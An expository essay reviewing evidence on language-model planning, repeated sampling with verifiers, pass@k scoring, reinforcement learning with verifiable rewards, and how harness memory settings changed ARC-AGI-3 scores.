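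| Planner or model | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The classical planner Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. It had 30 minutes and a modest amount of memory for each task. The language models ran on large clusters and used far more energy, so Gemini 3.1 Pro did not gain its lead with equal resources. Gemini was also not ahead in every domain. It solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23 in Childsnack, but 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31 in Rovers.

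These results refute the claim that bare language models cannot plan, if that means they cannot produce valid plans for new and difficult problems. They also undermine the inference that a model relies merely on recall if it does worse when names are disguised, at least for the best model. It solved 245 tasks with the original names and only 14 fewer with disguised ones. Corrêa and colleagues examined Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often identified a disguised task as Blocksworld or Sokoban, so memory of similar tasks may have helped. But in the four domains that it never identified, disguising the names reduced its total only from 141 to 134.

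Names still affect how well some reasoning models plan. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) replaced ordinary names with ones chosen to cause failures, and success rates fell steeply, most of all in Blocksworld. In one of the other domains, the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 60% to 98% when the researchers had it translate the names back into everyday terms. The model could evidently solve these problems, but not reliably with the replacement names.

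Only the part of the original thesis about guarantees still holds. No score guarantees that a model will return only valid plans or find a plan whenever one exists, and Corrêa and colleagues concede both points. Classical planners also keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan. A sceptic is justified in saying that models "cannot guarantee" their plans, but most people would read "can't plan" as a stronger claim, since people cannot guarantee their plans either.

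### Plans that an agent has to carry out

A model can also plan while it acts. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared this online approach with an offline one, in which the model returned a complete plan, on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. When working online, the model used tools to inspect and change the situation, and a single impossible action ended the run.

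The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline, but no agent solved more than 40% online. In principle, acting online should not be harder, because an agent can read the task, make the whole plan as it would offline and then execute it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent with enough calls can match the offline result this way. The agents instead made changes without first checking the current situation, and most failed runs ended with an impossible action. Adding a critic or a memory of past attempts did not help.

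So a system can plan worse than the model inside it. But these percentages don't establish the limit for 2026, because the four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and older model, and results varied more between models than between prompting methods or agent designs. The failure to recognise impossible tasks is harder to dismiss, because it matches the earlier result for o1-preview. Across all the models and methods, fewer than 10% of the runs on impossible tasks ended with the right verdict.

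### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 the argument came to centre on a different puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

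In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to study how reasoning models perform as a problem grows. They tested models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, and compared some of them with versions that do not reason at length. The models had no tools and had to list every move. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator then replayed the moves and accepted any legal route to the goal, not only the shortest.

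Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with a few more they almost never succeeded. Near that point their reasoning traces also became shorter, although they had most of their permitted tokens left. Models without long reasoning failed earlier. The models failed at about the same number of discs even when the prompt contained the algorithm for the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

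In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the length of the answers is a separate difficulty. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 12-disc solution but not the 13-disc one. The failures began well below that size, so Lawsen adds that models may stop early on purpose. One model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. A simulator that accepts only complete solutions would score such an answer as a failure, even if the model could have continued.

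The revised Apple paper answers much of this objection. With eight discs, which need 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, and with ten discs it came within about the first 100. A list that merely breaks off contains no illegal move, so neither the token limit nor a decision to stop explains these errors. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs. Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, which involves ferrying pairs of people in a small boat. It has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, and the original paper had scored models as failing it. The revision removes those cases but reports that models already failed with three pairs, a problem that takes 11 moves.

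Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of a list of moves. The models answered in fewer than 5,000 tokens with "very high" accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. The full list of 32,767 moves would not have fitted in the original test. In this version, the model supplies the method and a computer runs the program to produce the moves.

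The Apple team defends its ban on tools by comparing it to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answers and wants to see the students' understanding. This is a good reason for the test, and the result holds for what the team tested, a model of early 2025 that had to write every move itself. The result does not support the broader claim that AI cannot solve the puzzle with 15 discs. Lawsen's result counts against that claim, but it gives little evidence of whether the model could follow its own method by hand for thousands of moves. It may not show much reasoning either, since the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

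### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The calculation for a thousand cup swaps can be generalized to argue that language models must fail at long tasks. If errors are independent and a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all s steps right with probability p^s. With p = 0.999, it would solve the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, about 36% of the time, since 0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36. With twenty discs, its chance would be less than 1 in 10^455. To have an even chance with twenty discs, it could make only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

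Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, has made the same argument against autoregressive models in general. He argues that every token has some chance of introducing an error, so a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. Lawsen cites a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues for a version of this argument and replies that it doesn't account for a model's ability to adapt to its own limits.

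The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that nothing later repairs an error. The Apple results don't fit constant accuracy well. If "nearly perfect" with five discs means 97%, the error rate is about one in a thousand moves, and at that rate a model should still solve the eight-disc puzzle 78% of the time. Accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzle grew. Randomness in picking tokens does not explain the fall, because R1 also failed, and slightly earlier, with that randomness switched off.

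The assumption that nothing repairs an error matters most. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player can undo a legal move in the wrong direction. A model that writes a trace can also notice a mistake and go back. The Apple team found that correct solutions often followed wrong ones in puzzles of medium difficulty, but did not see this at larger sizes. The argument therefore shows why a long answer needs some means of correction, but does not prove that every long answer fails.

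### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER that corrects errors at every step. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had already noted that models failed mainly when they had to write the entire solution at once. MAKER instead asks for one move per call. Each call contains the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the harness inserts into the next call without working out the position itself.

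For each move, the system samples several answers and accepts the first one to get k votes ahead of every other. Suppose there is only one wrong alternative. Each vote then changes the correct answer's lead by one, upwards with probability p and downwards with probability 1 − p, and the chance that it wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing twenty discs without an error is about 99.9%. With k = 2, that chance would be about 35%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

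The formula still multiplies the chances of success over all the steps. Voting removes the assumption that errors go uncorrected, but adds the assumption that repeated answers to the same step do not share the same mistake. If a model makes the same mistake on a particular step more than half the time, adding votes makes the wrong move more likely to be chosen.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared mistakes by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full task, some steps were unusually difficult, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system therefore discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often came from confused reasoning. Error rates rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once an answer passed 700 tokens.

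With k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves with no errors. This refutes the claim that a system built on language models must fail on long tasks because the model has a constant error rate. It does not refute the Apple result, which concerned a model that had to produce the whole sequence in one answer. The difference comes from MAKER's voting and its fresh, short context for each move, rather than from knowledge of the method, since both prompts could contain the algorithm.

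MAKER's success also depends on the task splitting into small steps that the model usually gets right. Here people chose the steps and supplied the strategy, which raises the wider question of how much credit the people who design a pipeline deserve. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early tests on multiplication in which models also split the task.

### Is following a known procedure planning?

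Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which produces a strategy, from execution, which carries it out, and they say their experiment is about execution. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish knowing the actions from being able to assemble them into a sequence that works, and they say planning requires both. MAKER's prompt contains the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, so its model does not have to work out how to assemble the moves. MAKER is therefore no evidence that its model can plan.

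The same reasoning weakens the Apple paper as evidence that models cannot plan. Shojaee and colleagues point out that finding a solution ought to take more work than following one, yet giving the models the algorithm made no difference to where they failed. Most likely, the models had trouble carrying out the steps whether or not they were given the algorithm. The River Crossing result is better evidence about planning, because the solution is short and each move requires a choice among several boatloads. But Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training, in which case it would also be a test of familiarity.

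Someone could also apply this strict standard to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in Blocksworld often put every block on the table and built the goal from there. This recipe works for any such problem when the length of the plan doesn't matter, but the model still had to select it and fit it to stacks it had not seen. Human planners rely on recipes in the same way. Sceptics also treated failure at Blocksworld as evidence that models could not plan, even though the same recipe would have been enough to succeed.

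Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes through a warehouse, is a better test because one wrong push can make the goal impossible and no simple procedure works for every layout. Of the 45 Sokoban tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved 14 of the disguised ones.

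## Many attempts and an outside checker

In the LLM-Modulo loop and in MAKER, a language model did better because it could try more than once and something else chose among its answers. When a verifier makes the choice, the method is called generate-and-test. Its results depend on the number of attempts and the quality of the verifier.

### One success in k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, usually averaged over a set of problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to test Codex, an OpenAI model that shares its name with the later coding agent. The test had 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the output.

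Making exactly k attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of attempts, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only wrong answers. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average.

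Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and five are correct. About 58% of the possible sets of 10 attempts contain no correct answer, so pass@10 is about 42%. A user who takes a single answer gets a correct one 5% of the time. Putting 5% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 40%, because this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

The best version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. Chen and colleagues explain that the second figure assumes an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best attempt. When they instead picked the attempt whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model, the score was 44.5%, a gain of about seven points over one attempt instead of about 40.

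### Four scores for the same attempts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. Four common ways of scoring five independent attempts give very different results.

| Score | What counts as success | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@5 | At least one attempt is right | Whether the model can find the answer in five tries | 99% |
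| Majority vote | The most common answer is right | Whether the model gives the right answer more often than any other | 68% |
| Best of 5 with a learned judge | The answer the judge picks is right | The model's answers and the judge's ability to recognise a good one | From 8% to 99% |
| All five, or pass^5 | Every attempt is right | Reliability | 8% |

A learned judge is a network trained to score answers. However accurate it is, it succeeds when all five answers are right and fails when all five are wrong, so its success rate must lie between the values in the last row and the first.

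The chance that all k attempts succeed is the relevant score for a company that runs an agent every day without checking its work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in eight scientific domains. In two of them, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra and identifying inorganic substances, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% after four to six attempts. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures don't establish a limit for agents in late 2026.

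### Where an oracle comes from

In mathematics, an oracle verifier can be a proof checker. Lean, a programming language for proofs, comes with a program that checks every step and accepts only complete arguments. Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

Games provide an oracle too, because their rules determine whether the player has won, and VAL provides one for formal planning problems. But winning a game does not show whether each move was good, and the player can make many attempts only if it can start again after losing.

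Unit tests are less complete because they check a program's output only for the inputs they contain. A program can pass them all and still fail on another input.

Some benchmarks check answers using information that people would not have in real use. A mathematics test comes with an answer key, but anyone who had the key would not need the model's answer. Software repair benchmarks usually check a fix by running tests that programmers wrote for the original human fix, which a developer with a new bug does not have yet.

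This difference matters in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested older models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. It covered two sets of mathematical word problems, formal proofs in Lean, competitive programming and the repair of real software. In software repair, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and produced at least one working fix for 56% with 250 attempts per problem. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

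Making several attempts with a weaker model can also be cheaper than making one with a better model. In the same harness, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software problems for $10.80, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The comparison assumes that the tests can identify the working fix at no extra cost.

A small Llama model produced at least one correct answer in 100 attempts on 82.9% of word problems from the MATH dataset, and in 10,000 attempts on 98.4%. Over the same range, choosing an answer by majority vote or with a learned judge raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. These methods often failed to pick out a correct answer when there was one. Saying that the small model "solves 98% of MATH" would be misleading, because the 98.4% figure relies on the answer key to identify correct attempts.

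Brown and colleagues also found errors in the automatic checks. For 11.3% of the software problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same program. In competitive programming, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests. Rejecting a correct answer makes a system look worse than it is, though more attempts can sometimes get around this. Accepting a wrong answer is more serious, because the search then stops.

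### When a checker accepts wrong answers

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is right, and a verifier accepts all of those but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p is 5% and f is 10%, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts 50 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 34% of the time. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but an accepted answer is still right about 34% of the time.

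A better verifier raises the ceiling on accuracy. If it accepts only 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), an accepted answer is right 84% of the time. An oracle accepts no wrong answers, so every accepted answer is right. If two checkers each accept 10% of wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, only 1% of wrong answers will pass both.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this problem in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They tested models on the 164 problems OpenAI had used to test Codex and on a second set of simple programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs for each of the 164 problems.

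Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of them, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. Those models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. In the example above, with a penalty of 1, an accepted answer is worth 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32 on average, so it is better not to ask the model at all.

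More attempts can also lower the accuracy of accepted answers across a mixed set of problems. On problems the model gets right half the time, 91% of the answers the same verifier accepts are correct, and the search ends quickly. The problems that still have no accepted answer after many attempts are mostly hard ones, for which the share of accepted answers that are correct may be 34% or less.

These results refute the idea that enough attempts can make any weak model as good as a strong one, but they do not show that generate-and-test fails in general. The verifier was a handful of human-written tests per problem, about eight on average in the first set, and more thorough tests would raise the ceiling.

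### Discoveries by a proposer and an evaluator

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied generate-and-test to open problems. A language model wrote variations on a short program, and an evaluator ran and scored each one. The harness put some of the best programs into later prompts so the model could build on them. One program produced 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, more than anyone had found before. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and could change much larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

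The system needed the model to write programs and the evaluator to identify the best one, which the model could not do reliably. The discoveries therefore count against the claim that systems built on language models cannot find anything new. They are weaker evidence about a bare model, which would have to recognise its own success. People also chose problems for which candidate solutions are easy to score.

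Most open problems in mathematics call for a proof, which is harder to score. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a proof checker that is also available outside the benchmark.

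The harness gave each model a command line, an editor, persistent memory, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, and let it delegate work to subagents. In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 conjectures. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The average cost per solved conjecture therefore rose from roughly $10,000 to at least $44,000. A further 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

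GPT-6 Astra's success rate also varied by problem. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts. It disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, in two of four attempts. One of those was in the official run but cost $405, so it did not count towards the score. "GPT-6 Astra solves 3% of these problems" and "GPT-6 Astra has solved five of them" are both accurate, but the second leaves out cost and failed attempts.

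The oracle makes the test harder, because a system may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, describes an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem. The solution took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from the Lean library.

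By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The five are therefore not a ceiling for AI systems. Turning the 17 into a success rate would require knowing how many attempts failed and what they cost.

### Would random typing pass too?

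A sceptic can object that an oracle makes success too easy. A monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce a correct proof, and the proof checker would accept it, but nobody would say that the monkey can do mathematics. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every text a nonzero probability will solve every problem given unlimited attempts.

A random typist would need far too many attempts to find a program that passes the tests. A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so there are roughly 10^395 strings of 200 characters, the length of a short program. Even if 10^100 of them passed, the typist would need about 10^295 attempts to find one. A computer making a billion billion attempts per second since the beginning of the universe would have made fewer than 10^36.

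A model that needs 1,000 attempts therefore does nearly all of the narrowing of the search itself. The oracle chooses one of 1,000 candidates, which narrows the search by a factor of 1,000 at most. The remaining factor of about 10^292 comes from what the model learned in training.

The objection is serious when the answers are short. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 1,024 times per question would give a pass@1,024 of about 64%, so the oracle could be supplying the whole answer.

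Results from Pythia, a family of older models, fit this distinction. No Pythia model solved any competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Yet on MATH, where only the final answer had to match, a tiny Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Many of its correct answers were probably guesses. A high pass@k is good evidence of ability only if random guessing with the same number of attempts would score much lower.

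### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers also use verifiers during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries each training problem several times and a verifier checks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the correct responses and less likely to produce the incorrect ones. This method has been central to developing reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

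Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give right answers it could already find in many attempts. To test this, they compare the trained model with its base model, the network before this training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts.

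An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but reduces the rate on B to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can still solve only A.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. They conclude that this kind of training does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's reasoning traces extended what a model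 could solve.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) also finds that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that the usual measure gives credit for correct answers reached by guessing or faulty reasoning. When an attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, the trained models score higher than their base models at every number of attempts. But guessing cannot fully explain the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues also saw base models overtake trained ones over many attempts in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

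Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. During training, a model usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If it has a one-in-eight chance of success, its pass@256 is already practically 100%, so more training on that problem cannot raise the score but can make the model's answers less varied. They found that the trained model could solve some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

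Even those new solutions are open to two interpretations. Training may have created them, or it may have made very rare solutions common. A base model with a one in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. But a base model gives every text some probability, so calling a solution "already there" means little without specifying a number of attempts.

The latest results suggest that the outcome depends on the kind of training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts contains a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore argues that the hardest problems need some outside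 structure before a model can learn anything from rewards.

Partial credit is one such structure. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) asked a small model to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded it for coming closer to the exact words. This changed learning radically compared with all-or-nothing rewards, which is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only select from what a model already does. But the verifier needed the exact target, which would not be available for an unsolved problem.

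Yue and colleagues had suggested that training a model to act over several turns might succeed where training had not in the single-answer cases they studied. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. In its tests of small models on multi-turn tasks, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, with each of three training algorithms.

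On the other side, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training, a difference of one problem if the test had 30. It calls this evidence that training does not expand ability "decisive", though the experiment cost about three dollars. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) more usefully distinguishes between keeping rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones. Ordinary training mainly makes common solutions reliable. The paper's evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

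Yue and colleagues' result is well supported for small models trained by marking single answers right or wrong, but it does not establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. The comparison also favours the base model by allowing it hundreds of attempts and using an outside checker to pick the right one. A user who asks once and has no answer key gains a great deal when training raises the chance of a right answer from 2% to 90%, even if the base model could already produce that answer.

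## The claim that language models cannot remember or learn on the job

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights before its release, but ordinary use does not. Sceptics conclude from this that a language model cannot remember what happens to it or learn on the job. That conclusion does not hold for all four meanings of "memory". To illustrate them, suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to prepare its invoices.

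| Kind of memory | How long it lasts | What it holds for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights | Until developers retrain the model | What an invoice is |
| The current context | Until the session ends or the harness removes it | A correction from ten minutes ago |
| Notes the model chooses to keep | As long as the notes survive and the model reads them | "This client pays in euros" |
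| Weights that change with experience | Until later changes overwrite it | Familiarity with the firm's habits, with nothing to look up |

Most current products have the first three, and the sceptical argument is about the fourth. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that language models "don't get better over time the way a human would". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told him in an interview that October, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

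Patel argues that employees are useful mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements with practice. A model with frozen weights may improve during a session, but the next session starts with the same network. He also anticipates the reply that a model could keep notes. He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each play once and leave, while the teacher writes better instructions for the next. He argues that no student would play well on the first try, however good the instructions became.

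The reply is still right that fixed weights do not imply fixed behaviour. A program that averages all the measurements in a file never changes, but its estimate improves as the file grows. This requires that the file be kept and that the program have a good rule for using it. Whether a language model can learn on the job likewise depends on what the harness preserves and how well the model uses it.

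### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to this dispute because players have to learn each game while playing it. A game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a model by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number human testers took. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level. Taking 20 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 25%, and taking 100 earns 1%. The baseline is the upper median among the testers who finished the level, and a model that beats it earns a capped bonus. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a model spends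 thinking between them does not affect its score.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is. The benchmark score is the average over all games. A model can score 50% by finishing every level with about 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline, so the score isn't the share of games solved.

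There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55. ARC Prize tests commercial models on one hidden set, which it calls semi-private, and uses the other for its competition. *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that explore unknown environments by writing programs, used the public games because neither hidden set is available for general academic use. Scores on different sets are not interchangeable, and the sets' relative difficulty is unclear. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* says the public games are easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

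### OpenAI changes two settings

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that researchers who looked through the model's attempts saw it spend a long time on each move and make little progress.

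They traced much of the trouble to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of long conversations. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and insights that had led to those moves.

The researchers then rebuilt the harness on OpenAI's Responses API, a developer interface for running its models. They first kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, a setting called retained reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol then reasoned less before each move and followed more coherent strategies. Next they replaced the cut-off with compaction, which preserved more of what the model had learned and left more free space in its context window.

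On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. With both settings switched on, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI was testing its own model, and it reports only one score for the two settings together, so their separate contributions are unknown. The experiment is still strong evidence that the official harness limited the model's performance. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, and the model produced fewer output tokens, so longer thinking cannot explain the improvement.

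The gain has to be measured from 13.3%, since the 7.8% comes from other games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the 30.2% was a semi-private score with the official harness. It also reports the response of François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, who rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every developer, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

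### GPT-6 Astra with and without its provider's software

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with the Standard harness, which relies on the model's own notes, and with the Provider Adapter, which uses retained reasoning and compaction. It ran both tests at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
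|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best score with the Standard harness. ARC Prize reports a single run as a matter of policy, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

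In the Standard column, Astra unexpectedly did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that working privately, and the harness discards it.

The 96.7% also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to retain, and the gain must have come from compaction or something else in how the Adapter handles the conversation. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning state that the Adapter preserves, so outsiders can't determine where the gain came from.

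Astra also learned quickly. At max effort with the Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. A player trying moves at random would need far more. Astra's weights did not change from the first level to the last, so these results refute the claim that a system with a frozen network cannot learn during a task.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models that all have the same minimal interface and must choose what to write down, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the context management its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

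### Scores from different tests, side by side

Many readers first saw the answers to these two questions mixed together. The table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts 99.9% for Astra in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Astra ran with the company's own harness. The Next Web repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% comparison in its launch coverage without mentioning the harness, and later acknowledged the omission. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, still an eightfold increase.

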